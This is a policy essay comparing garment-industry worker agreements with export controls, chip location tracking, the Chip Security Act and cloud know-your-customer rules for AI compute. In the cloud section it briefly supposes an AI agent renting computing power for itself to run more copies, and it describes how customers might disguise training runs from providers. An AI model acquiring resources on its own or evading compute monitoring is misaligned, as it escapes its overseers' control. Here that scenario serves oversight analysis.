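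Interviews can reach people who would never ring a complaint line. If four workers on a large farm knew about an abusive crew leader and auditors interviewed a random half of the workforce, the auditors would have only about a 6% chance of missing all four, though they would still have to persuade one of them to talk. WSR Network calls the programme uniquely successful against sexual harassment and gender-based violence in US agriculture, but the network promotes agreements of this kind, so its praise is weak evidence without the underlying figures.

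### How good the results are

The Dindigul labour groups counted 185 complaints between April and December 2022. The parties resolved 182 of them, 163 within a week. Only 23 concerned gender-based violence or harassment, and all of those led to a remedy. The other complaints included unpaid wages, dirty toilets and bad canteen food.

These figures come from signatories, who worked from the union's and the company's records. The Dindigul Agreement Oversight Committee, which also includes the brands and Eastman, welcomed the report in its *Oversight Committee Statement on the Progress During the First Year* (2023). That offers some reassurance, but every member except the independent chair represented a party that would benefit from good results.

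There are also signs of carelessness. The labour groups give the number of complaints from women as 177 in one place and 170 in another. They say that problems such as the canteen food recur, so "resolved" evidently does not always mean fixed. The often-repeated figure of 5,000 workers is the site's capacity, but when the union trained everyone who worked there in 2022, it counted about 1,900 workers, plus managers, drivers and other staff.

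A count of complaints is in any case a poor measure of harm, because it also depends on how many victims speak:

*complaints* = *incidents* × *share that victims report*

If women suffer 100 incidents and report 5% of them, the factory records five complaints. If an agreement cuts the incidents to 40 and half are now reported, it records 20. Complaints have quadrupled even though harassment has fallen by more than half. A brand that reads complaint totals like accident statistics would punish the factory for improving, and the owner would learn to keep his workers quiet. The labour groups make this point too, and aim for "zero suppression" before zero complaints. A fall in complaints is also ambiguous. Complaints dropped in December 2022 after the senior manager's dismissal, probably because he had caused many of them, but renewed fear could equally cause a drop.

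Better evidence comes from Jerrentrup and Kuruvilla (2024), academic researchers who did not sign the agreement. Their *Dindigul Agreement to Eliminate Gender-based Violence and Harassment Year 2 Progress Report* found that workers trusted the system and did not fear retaliation. By then workers had raised more than 200 complaints, mostly about health and safety, according to Global Labor Justice's *GLJ Investor Guidance on Dindigul Agreement* (2025). The parties had resolved all the harassment complaints, 73% of them in regular meetings between the union and managers. Trust matters more here than the resolution rate, because every complaint could be resolved even if frightened workers raised only trivial ones.

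The US government also accepted that the agreement worked. In 2022 its customs agency banned imports from Natchi Apparel because of signs of forced labour, and lifted the ban after six weeks on the ground that the agreement had dealt with them. The agency relied on evidence from the labour groups, so this isn't an independent finding. The ban also makes the agreement's own effect harder to isolate, because losing access to the American market gave the company a strong reason to listen to its workers even without an agreement.

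The business results are weaker evidence still. Workers' output rose by 16% between 2021 and 2022, and staff turnover fell by 67%. But the murder and an international campaign against the factory may well have driven unusual numbers of workers away in 2021.

The main published assessment of the Lesotho agreements is by Workers' Rights Watch, which receives and investigates the complaints and punishes offenders. Its *Lesotho* (2023) reports "major strides" against harassment over three years. Workers' Rights Watch is well placed to know, but it was judging its own work. The Worker Rights Consortium, which also praises the results, helped to negotiate the agreements.

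### Whether the model transfers

Saage-Maaß and Korn (2021), citing expert opinion in *Lessons Learnt from the Bangladesh Accord*, write that an Accord-style agreement could in principle protect other labour and human rights in other countries. They expect each agreement to cover only one industry and perhaps one region, because its strength lies in being specific. They also set conditions, including measurable duties with deadlines, an equal say for workers, independent monitoring, and complaints procedures that protect people from reprisals.

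Dindigul supports the claim, with some changes to the conditions. A brand can require an owner to install sprinklers by June, but nobody can sensibly set a deadline for eliminating 90% of harassment. The duties therefore have to be procedural, such as training everyone within 90 days, admitting the union and carrying out the assessor's decision. Procedural duties can also protect union rights. In 2009 Fruit of the Loom agreed with a Honduran union federation to open a new factory, rehire workers who had lost their jobs when an earlier one closed, and recognise their union. A joint committee settles disputes, with arbitration as a last resort.

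The model also needs insiders to trust whoever takes their complaints, which is hard to write into a contract. TTCU had helped women with domestic violence and other problems in their villages before it entered the factory, so workers trusted it more than they would have trusted a phone number on the factory wall. Sarosh Kuruvilla credits that earlier work in the final assessment, summarised in Cornell University's *India* (2025). He judged the agreement a success but thought it unclear whether it would work elsewhere.

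The union also used local knowledge to decide where to look for abuse. UNFPA's *Women garment workers organize against gender-based violence* reports that bus drivers had demanded sexual favours in return for waiting when women were late, and that factory owners had said the buses were contracted services and not their responsibility. OpenAI gave a similar answer about its Kenyan subcontractor. The Dindigul agreement covers the buses, and the union now has monitors on them.

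The contribution of the independent decision-makers is harder to judge. In Lesotho they are the whole system, but in Dindigul the assessors received no complaints about union rights in the first year, and the complaints committee was investigating one harassment case when the labour groups published their report. The possibility of an outside decision may have made managers more reasonable in the weekly meetings, as arbitration seems to have done for some brands under the Accord. But the early results are not enough to separate that effect from the effects of the union's presence or of goodwill among Eastman's senior managers.

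The buyers' threat to leave was weaker than it looks. Gap and PVH bought from Eastman but not from the Dindigul factories, so their leverage came from orders elsewhere in the company. Ecotextile News' *Agreement curbs GBVH but will brands return* reports that the number of workers at the site fell by 34% after the murder as orders declined. A buyer that has already left can no longer use that threat. The contract encourages brands to match their orders to Eastman's compliance but, unlike the Accord, does not commit them to any volume, so a factory could do everything the union asked and still have to lay off the women who had spoken up.

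Among AI suppliers, these conditions would be easiest to meet for data labellers, because they experience the harm themselves. An employee who sees a false address on a chip order suffers nothing if the chips are diverted, and he may earn a commission on the sale. Perhaps only two or three colleagues know about it. If three witnesses each have a 5% chance of reporting, the chance of a report is 14%. The garment agreements provide no evidence that such employees would come forward without a reward or a legal duty.

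The most obvious objection is that these agreements are small. Each covers one supplier, with five factories in the Lesotho agreement and a single complex of mills and garment units in the Dindigul one, while the Accord reached about 2,000 factories. Global Labor Justice replies that the model costs less than outside audits because the union and managers do most of the work. That may be true where such a union already exists, but elsewhere somebody has to pay to build one, and brands have little reason to fund an organisation that could take them to arbitration.

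The funding terms are vague as well. Eastman and the brands must help pay for training and for running the Dindigul programme, but the contract, unlike the Accord, sets no fee and leaves the details to the oversight committee. If the companies' contributions fall short, the union and its allies must find donors or do less.

The Dindigul contract took effect on 13 June 2022 for three years and could be renewed only by agreement. In 2025 Global Labor Justice was asking investors to press H&M, Gap and PVH to renew, and warned that the programme could not continue without them. It is unclear whether the three companies renewed. The Lesotho results date from May 2023, so they are a poor guide to the state of that programme in 2026.

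## What binds the makers and sellers of AI chips?

American law generally lets Nvidia sell chips to a developer in California without asking whether the developer's models are safe. But Nvidia needs a licence to sell its advanced chips to a company in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issues these licences. The licence requirement is the main binding standard for chip companies. It is binding because a regulator or prosecutor can punish a company that sells without a licence.

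### The export licence

The rules cover chips by classification number. Number 3A090 covers powerful AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. BIS scores a chip by how many calculations it does and how precise they are:

*score* = *trillions of operations per second* × *bits per operation*

Under the thresholds BIS set in October 2023, 3A090 covers chips that score 4,800 or more and some that score lower. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800.

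BIS grants or refuses a licence mostly according to the buyer, the country and current policy. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that the Trump administration has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to Chinese customers case by case. President Trump has repeatedly supported keeping the newer Blackwell chips out of China.

A seller can break the rules without being certain that a buyer is a front company. Under the Export Administration Regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids the facts. An exporter that gets a large order from a firm with no data centre therefore has to ask questions to establish who the customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. This is called a know-your-customer check.

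The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows a civil fine of up to $300,000 per violation (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also ban a company from exporting, which a chip designer with customers worldwide would probably fear more than the fines.

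Export controls still apply to a chip after it is sold. *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2025), a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that even a foreign data centre that only houses other companies' servers may be liable if restricted chips or sanctioned users are on its premises. The firm advises operators to find out who owns the chips, who has access to them and what the chips are used for.

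All these duties concern who gets the chip. The rules forbid some uses, such as weapons programmes, but they don't address whether a permitted buyer tests its models or could lose control of them. A developer in Texas can buy chips without American permission even if it is reckless, while a hospital in China may need that permission to buy a chip for reading scans.

### How much smuggling is there?

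Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. By October 2026 the company had changed its position, telling MIT Technology Review that the diversion authorities and journalists had found was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has, as the Argentine news site Infobae reports.

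The smallest and most careful estimate of chip smuggling comes from C4ADS, a nonprofit research group. It examined transactions between 2022 and 2025 and identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving along smuggling routes in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The Financial Times reported that $1 billion worth had secretly reached China in three months. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the first figure is about 450 chips and the second about 33,000.

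These figures measure different things. C4ADS counted transactions it could trace, so its total is closer to a minimum, while the newspaper tried to measure the whole trade through Southeast Asian ports. US authorities believe that billions of dollars' worth of chips have reached Chinese buyers, but this is hard to check because they have not published their method.

Prosecutors have brought a few cases. Singapore charged three men with fraud, reportedly because of evidence that chips were going to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In March 2026 American prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The cases show that investigators took the problem seriously, but charges are only accusations, and a few cases don't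 reveal the size of the trade.

The biggest open case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and major Nvidia customer. C4ADS linked it to a total of $4.6 billion in hardware purchases, but nobody has shown publicly how much of that hardware, if any, went to China illegally. American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating for more than a year. The Commerce Department's inquiry passed to the Justice Department after a senior Nvidia executive contacted Commerce officials, according to Infobae's summary of a New York Times report. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it will cooperate.

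Huang has defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed as normal and said Nvidia had "counted every one" of the company's chips. Nvidia may be right, but it earned money from these sales, and under the Accord a brand's own inspection was never enough to clear a factory.

The smuggling C4ADS could trace can therefore fairly be called "insignificant", but the true total may be much larger. If investigators discover one smuggled chip in 20, the true number is 20 times what they found. Comparing the total with China's whole capacity also hides the effect on individual companies. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. A shipment of 10,000 might be a small share of China's computing power and still give one developer a large new training cluster.

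### Measuring distance by reply time

BIS has few staff and no reliable way of learning where chips are after delivery. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* rates measuring signal delay as the most promising way to locate them remotely. Satellite positioning is less suitable because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre.

The check has four steps:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a message.
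2. The chip signs its reply with a secret key. This is an attestation, a cryptographic proof of the chip's identity.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.
4. Because a signal has a maximum speed, the reply time sets a maximum distance.

The message has to travel there and back, so:

*maximum distance* = *signal speed* × *reply time* ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a server in Singapore sends it a message and gets a reply 8 milliseconds later. The signal has to travel both ways, so the chip is at most 200 × 8 ÷ 2 = 800 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed,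 the limit would be 1,200 kilometres.

The method can show that a chip is near the server but not that it is far away. If a reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, or it could be in Johor on a busy network.

It also doesn't show a chip's exact address or who is using it, and it depends on having a trusted server nearby and on the chip keeping its key secret. A chip that doesn't answer may be stolen, broken or switched off, so someone still has to inspect at least a sample in person.

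Cost does not seem to be a major obstacle. CSIS estimated that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers at most $12.5 million a year, though the server estimate may be too high. A demonstration on H100 chips used servers rented from Google, so a regulator might not need to build its own network. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, found that signal checks were the cheapest of the main options, according to MIT Technology Review's reporting in Infobae.

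### The Chip Security Act

BIS has tried to tie exports to location before, in a 2025 rule that the Trump administration later revoked. Some foreign data centre operators could get a general authorisation only if they could verify that chips had stayed in the intended country. The rule named signal delay as one possible way to verify this, according to rebuilding.tech.

A bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would make such checks a general requirement. Its sponsors, who introduced it in May 2025, include Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, published by Huizenga's office. In June, Huizenga proposed adding a revised version to the annual defence bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print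 119–33* (2026).

The June version covers chips and computers under 3A090, 4A090 and some related numbers, if they are designed or marketed for data centres. When a company exports one, or moves it between or within foreign countries, the chip must have a "chip security mechanism". Chips that are already abroad and stay put would apparently escape the requirement. The Commerce Department could accept any of these methods:

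- regular inspections or stock counts at the approved site
- regular statements that every chip is accounted for, from an American company that keeps continuous control of them or from another organisation that Commerce considers reliable
- signal checks from a trusted server
- another method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The bill does not require signal checks, so a company with its own data centre in Malaysia might only have to count its chips and sign a statement.

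Commerce would have 210 days to report on the options, 270 days to propose rules and a year to finish them. It could ask anyone involved in designing, selling or distributing a chip for information, and keep a record of each chip's location and user. A breach would count as a breach of the Export Control Reform Act, with the same penalties.

The bill has become weaker over time. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the original with the version the committee passed. Rehman is not a lawyer, but quotes the text at length. The table also includes the June version.

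| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Duty to report possible diversion or tampering | Required | Required | Optional for Commerce |
| Deadline for a study of better mechanisms | One year | Two years | Two years |
| Action on that study | Commerce must require the mechanisms it approves | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

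The change to the reporting duty matters most. The March version required a company to tell BIS if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a check still failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. The company would have had to report a missing chip even without evidence of smuggling, much as the ban on goods from Xinjiang puts the burden of proof on the importer. Under the June version, Commerce "may" include such a duty in its rules. If it doesn't, a seller whose tracking system detects a problem could have no specific duty under the Act to report it.

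Inspections have a similar weakness. Rehman points out that "periodic" visits need not be random or unannounced, as many nuclear inspections are.

The June version of the bill doesn't direct Commerce to require a limit on where a chip will work, a physical change to the hardware or a kill switch, which would let someone disable the chip remotely. It also leaves Commerce's other powers alone, so it doesn't ban kill switches, although people often describe the bill as doing so.

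The mechanism requirement would also not apply to a company that manufactures chips but doesn't design them. TSMC, the alleged source of Huawei's diverted chips, would therefore be exempt, although ordinary export controls would still apply to it.

The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The Senate's version of the defence bill included it and two other bills on exports to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed all three on 3 December. Eastland, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reports that Scott's approval was the last the negotiators needed and that the bills had changed little.

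Congress still had to release the final text and pass the package, and as of November the administration had not endorsed the measures. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the package will probably pass. But in 2025 Nvidia led a successful campaign to remove another chip bill from the defence package, and any late change to the reporting duty would be easy to overlook.

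### The industry's objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable. In July 2025 it and other trade groups had asked for a full feasibility study before Congress passed anything. They feared that tracking would be costly and still fail to stop smuggling.

When the sponsors introduced the bill in May 2025, they said the technology already existed. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, though they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia has not confirmed this. Outside experts support his general point. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that Nvidia's own documents show the necessary key is already in its chips. IAPS thought a rollout might take as little as six months.

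The sponsors also changed the bill so that Commerce must study feasibility first, and the initial requirement can use only techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law. These changes address much of the complaint about untested technology, but they also give the industry another year to argue that a technique isn't ready.

Another objection is that suspicion of hidden controls could push foreign buyers towards non-American chips, as CSIS warned. Chinese officials have questioned whether Nvidia's chips contain such controls, and Nvidia has replied that they contain no kill switches or back doors. A signal check reveals only a rough location, not the customer's data, but that may not reassure a nervous government.

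The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) says that tracking could help exports, because better detection could allow looser controls and larger shipments to partners. A country that BIS now distrusts might get more chips if it could prove that its chips had not moved. The June version, however, only requires Commerce to recommend such changes, so sellers would take on a definite duty with no guarantee of looser controls.

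Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer in 2025 that location checks make sense only if the US government still wants to keep chips from China. If the government licenses the sale of a chip to China, knowing that the chip is there achieves little.

Foster plans to propose in 2027 that advanced chips should need a licence to operate, which each chip would have to verify before it could connect, according to Infobae. His plan might stop a chip from being useful in the wrong country, while the Chip Security Act would at best let BIS find out that the chip was there.

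This plan would give the government much more power over chips after the sale. It would also revive the fear of kill switches, which would be more justified than before. A licensing server that failed or came under attack could interrupt honest customers' work around the world, and a foreign government might reasonably worry that Washington would withhold licences in a trade dispute. The plan would need strict rules on who could refuse a licence and how quickly a customer could appeal.

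### Nvidia's own tracking rule

On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified in the Senate, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* describes the requirement as covering non-American neoclouds in general, while CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says it applies to "some" of them.

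Customers install a program on their servers that reads data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia. For the two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the program also includes attestation, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The neoclouds would use the results during BIS audits to show which chips they have and where. Nvidia also says it will check customers' sites after delivery.

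Nvidia has not announced a penalty for neoclouds that refuse, and TecnoAndroid found no starting date or precise method for checking location. But Nvidia can apply pressure. Earlier in 2026 it reportedly required Southeast Asian cloud companies to adopt Fleet Intelligence if they wanted to become official partners, who get preferred access to its scarce chips. A neocloud that lost its supply of new chips would soon lose customers.

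If Nvidia puts the requirement into its sales contracts, the requirement binds the neoclouds, but only Nvidia could enforce it. Nvidia would lose revenue by cutting off a customer, just as a clothing brand loses a cheap supplier when it leaves an unsafe factory. Under the Accord, unions could take a brand to arbitration for continuing to use that factory. Nobody outside Nvidia has a comparable claim if Nvidia keeps supplying a neocloud that fails a check, unless the sale also breaks export law.

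Coverage is also limited. The tool monitors more than 100,000 chips, worth about $3 billion at an assumed $30,000 each, while Megaspeed alone is linked to purchases of $4.6 billion. The announcement may not cover the buyers most likely to divert chips, because a distributor or shell company that buys chips to resell them is not a neocloud.

Even so, the announcement weakens the industry's claim that tracking is unworkable, since Nvidia is now prepared to impose it on its customers. If the Chip Security Act passes, Commerce could decide whether Fleet Intelligence is good enough and punish companies that fail to use an approved mechanism.

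### What a safety duty would add

A neocloud could pass all these checks while renting its chips to someone using them to plan a cyberattack. A separate BIS rule has restricted some remote access since 19 November 2026, but it is also meant to keep computing power from China. A safety duty would have to cover legitimate buyers, including those in the United States, to whom the Chip Security Act doesn't apply.

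Chips could provide some of the information. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes features that could verify how many chips a customer has connected and, where regulations allow it, limit the number. Suppose a regulator wanted to review any cluster of more than 10,000 chips. A developer could buy 5,000 from each of three sellers without any seller knowing the total. But the developer would need to connect the chips to train one large model, and the chips could detect that.

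The number of chips is only a rough guide to danger. A cluster of 20,000 chips might be forecasting the weather, while a stolen model running on a few dozen could do serious damage. To tell these apart, someone would need to verify the workload, meaning what the chips are computing. The original bill would have required Commerce to study ways of doing this, but a House draft of July 2025 removed that item, and the June 2026 version does not mention workloads.

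Nvidia would also be a poor judge of its customers' safety. There is no equivalent of a building code for deciding which training runs are too dangerous, whereas an Accord engineer could compare a column with an actual code, and a location check has a right answer. If sellers had to decide, they would probably either approve everyone or refuse small customers whose business they could afford to lose.

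It would be more practical to require sellers to report large sales, both domestic and foreign, and to stop supplying a developer when a regulator finds a serious breach. The regulator would judge the danger and the seller would apply the pressure, as the inspector and the brands did in Bangladesh. The duty would have to bind every major chip designer, because a developer that lost Nvidia's chips could otherwise turn to Google's or AMD's.

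The record of chips and users described in the Chip Security Act would be a useful start. Rehman argues that it could later help verify an international treaty on AI. But the Act does not require Commerce to keep the record, which would leave out every chip that stays in the United States.

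## What binds cloud providers?

A chip designer loses much of its control over a customer once the chips ship. A cloud provider keeps the chips and rents them out by the hour, so it knows how much each customer uses and can stop the service at any time. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argued that governments can therefore control cloud access more precisely than chip sales. An exporter cannot recover chips that reach the wrong users, and a buyer can combine several small purchases into a large cluster.

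The main rules that bind cloud providers do not require them to assess whether a customer's model is dangerous. US export rules limit how much computing power foreign data centres can rent to Chinese companies, and European financial rules oblige the largest cloud companies to help keep banks' systems running.

### Four roles for a cloud provider

Governments that regulate AI developers mostly depend on what the developers tell them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud providers act as intermediaries between developers and regulators. It would give providers four roles similar to those airlines already have in aviation security. An airline must have a security plan, keep passenger records, check passengers' identities and refuse to let some of them board.

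| Role | What the provider would do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Securing systems | Protect models, data and equipment from attack | Stop a thief from copying a developer's model |
| Keeping records | Log which customers used how much computing power | Help investigators trace a harmful model to its developer |
| Verifying claims | Check what customers have told the regulator | Confirm that a developer reported a training run above the legal threshold |
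| Enforcing rules | Limit or cut off a customer's access | Shut down an AI system that spreads like a computer worm |

Rules on developers would stay in place, and the cloud provider would help a regulator find out who was breaking them. Providers already have some similar duties under various laws, which require them to report child sexual abuse material, restrict terrorist content and protect personal data.

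The comparison with airlines is weakest on enforcement. An airline that turns a passenger away loses one fare, whereas Google would lose about $40 billion a year if it cut off Anthropic, based on Anthropic's reported spending plans. A provider with that much revenue at stake has a strong incentive to believe its customer. The regulator would therefore have to decide when a provider must suspend service, and penalise any provider that refused.

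### What a provider can see

To send a bill, a provider has to know who is paying and how many chips the customer used for how long. As Egan and Heim point out, it can convert these chip-hours into an estimate of the total number of calculations:

*total operations* = *chips* × *seconds* × *peak operations per second* × *share of peak achieved*

Suppose a customer rents 30,000 H100s for 100 days. Each chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. The total is about 1.03 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the 10²⁶ at which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report a training run. But the provider may have to guess what percentage the run achieves. If it is 30%, the total is 7.7 × 10²⁵ and the developer would not have had to report the run. Chip-hours are therefore good enough for identifying the very largest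 customers, but unreliable for deciding whether a run near the threshold exceeds it.

Heim and colleagues think providers could probably also tell what type of work a customer is doing. A provider can measure network traffic and power use without opening the customer's files. When thousands of chips train one model, they stay busy for weeks and constantly exchange results. Chips that answer users' questions send more of their traffic outside the data centre, and their load rises and falls with users' daily activity.

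This has become less reliable as training methods have changed. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its training producing answers and receiving scores for them, which can look much like serving users. A customer that wanted to hide a training run could also pause it now and then or add meaningless traffic. Heim and colleagues list resistance to such evasion among the unsolved problems.

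A provider cannot currently verify which data a customer used to train a model, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. "Confidential computing" might eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but it needs more research. For now, a provider could tell a regulator that a customer had probably trained a very large model in March, but the regulator would have to ask the customer what the model was.

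### Checking who the customer is

When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, American cloud providers did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim proposed borrowing know-your-customer checks from banking. Microsoft had already suggested something similar.

Under this scheme, the government would set a threshold measured in total operations and revise it as training became more efficient. Above the threshold, a provider would have to identify the customer, look for signs of fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile. The Commerce Department would need expert staff to run the scheme. It could also forbid providers to sell large amounts of computing power to companies on the Entity List, the US government's trade blacklist.

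Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers because they thought it would take business from American companies and push China to build its own capacity. They also thought identity checks could guard against AI agents. An agent might one day try to rent computing power for itself, for example to run more copies, and a provider that required its customers to be legitimate legal entities could stop it.

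A developer could stay below the reporting threshold by splitting its work between cloud providers, just as it could split a chip order between sellers. Egan and Heim therefore wanted providers to cooperate, and asked the government to explain how providers could share information without breaking antitrust law. A regulator could also add up a developer's use across providers itself, if the reporting threshold for each provider were low enough.

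In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a narrower version. American providers that rent out computing infrastructure would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal rested partly on an order about foreign hackers that President Trump had signed in January 2021 and partly on Biden's 2023 order. Heim and colleagues welcomed it as a start on record keeping and wanted to extend it to American customers.

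Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The order on hackers did not depend on it, but Commerce does not seem to have issued a final rule, so the general duty to identify cloud customers still appears to be only a proposal.

Narrower checks have become binding through export licences. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register set conditions for sending chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. One is that the recipient must rigorously screen its customers to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. BIS's November 2026 rule requires similar checks for data centres in much of the world.

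### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could apparently rent them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips, largely because companies built data centres there to sell computing power to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which it released on 16 November. It took effect when the government published it on 19 November.

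A neocloud in Osaka might order H100s and plan to rent some to a Chinese developer. The seller needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will give such customers more than 12,000,000 units of "aggregate total processing performance". The restriction covers companies with headquarters in China, Macau or any of about 20 other countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran. It also covers their foreign subsidiaries, so the developer could not avoid it by signing through one in Singapore.

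Total processing performance, or TPP, is the score that BIS already uses to decide which chips to control: trillions of operations per second times bits per operation. (BIS counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations.) Adding up the scores of all the chips gives the aggregate. An H100 scores 15,832 in National Law Review's exact figure, so the threshold comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

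Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers, as National Law Review's estimates show.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is a low threshold. At roughly 10 kilowatts for a server with eight chips, 758 H100s draw about one megawatt, whereas in May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips would need more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations, though they could still adapt an existing model or serve one to many users. Unless BIS raises the threshold, it will cover smaller and smaller installations as chips improve.

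It is less clear whose use counts towards the total. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from the Osaka neocloud, each is far below the threshold, but together they use about 15.8 million TPP. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises operators to tally use by customer group. National Law Review describes the threshold as covering what a data centre provides to all such companies, so a cautious operator would track both totals.

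The neocloud could not avoid the rule by renting out 400 chips in Osaka and 400 in Tokyo if the two sites shared workloads as one system. BIS counts such sites as "linked data centres", even if the connection is only digital. A Chinese developer might still rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated providers. Training one large model across them would be awkward, because the chips need to exchange data constantly, but running copies of a finished model would be easy. The threshold is therefore probably better at limiting training than use.

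Indirect customers can also trigger the licence requirement. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), this can happen if the neocloud rents its chips to a Korean company that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

### Changes after the sale

If the neocloud instead bought its chips for Japanese customers and took on the Chinese developer a year later, it needs the licence itself. BIS treats the new use as a transfer of the chips within Japan, although nobody has moved them. The duty also applies to an operator that had no part in the original import. Sellers who ship chips without a licence must warn the recipient about this duty (National Law Review, 2026).

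Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after publication, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS reviews these applications case by case, whereas Katten notes that BIS normally presumes against direct sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies. The rule therefore does not ban renting, and BIS could in principle approve a large contract with conditions.

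BIS also says that part of the practice was already illegal. On its reading, a rule from 2023 requires a licence when a Chinese company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its computing power. The two tests can give different answers:

- A site with 1,000 H100s that rents 600 to a Chinese company is below the new threshold but fails the older test, because the company uses 60% of the site.
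- A site with 10,000 H100s that rents 2,000 to a Chinese company passes the older test at 20% but is far above the new threshold.

BIS encourages companies that broke the older rule to report themselves. This is awkward for operators, because many had reason to think renting was legal.

### What sellers have to ask

The rule is meant to stop a chip seller from avoiding all this by learning as little as possible about its customers. To show that it lacked knowledge, the seller must obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must establish whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls the data centre's customers. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

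This avoids a recurring problem in earlier export enforcement, where officials had to show what a seller knew or had avoided learning. The seller now faces legal risk if a customer doesn't respond to its questions.

The duties also spread through private contracts. Katten advises data centres to forbid restricted use and resale in their customer contracts, and to reserve the right to audit, suspend or drop a customer. It also suggests that lenders treat a breach of export rules as a default on the loan. A neocloud that borrowed heavily to buy its chips might well worry more about defaulting than about action by a federal agency.

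Computing power that serves only a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop, is exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption does not cover any system that generates text, images or other new content. A data centre can check a customer's ownership from documents, but it cannot easily prove that the customer's chips run only a recommender system and are never used to train a language model. Katten also found a contradiction in the rule's introduction, which suggests that operators serving recommender systems need a licence after 90 days. It advised companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

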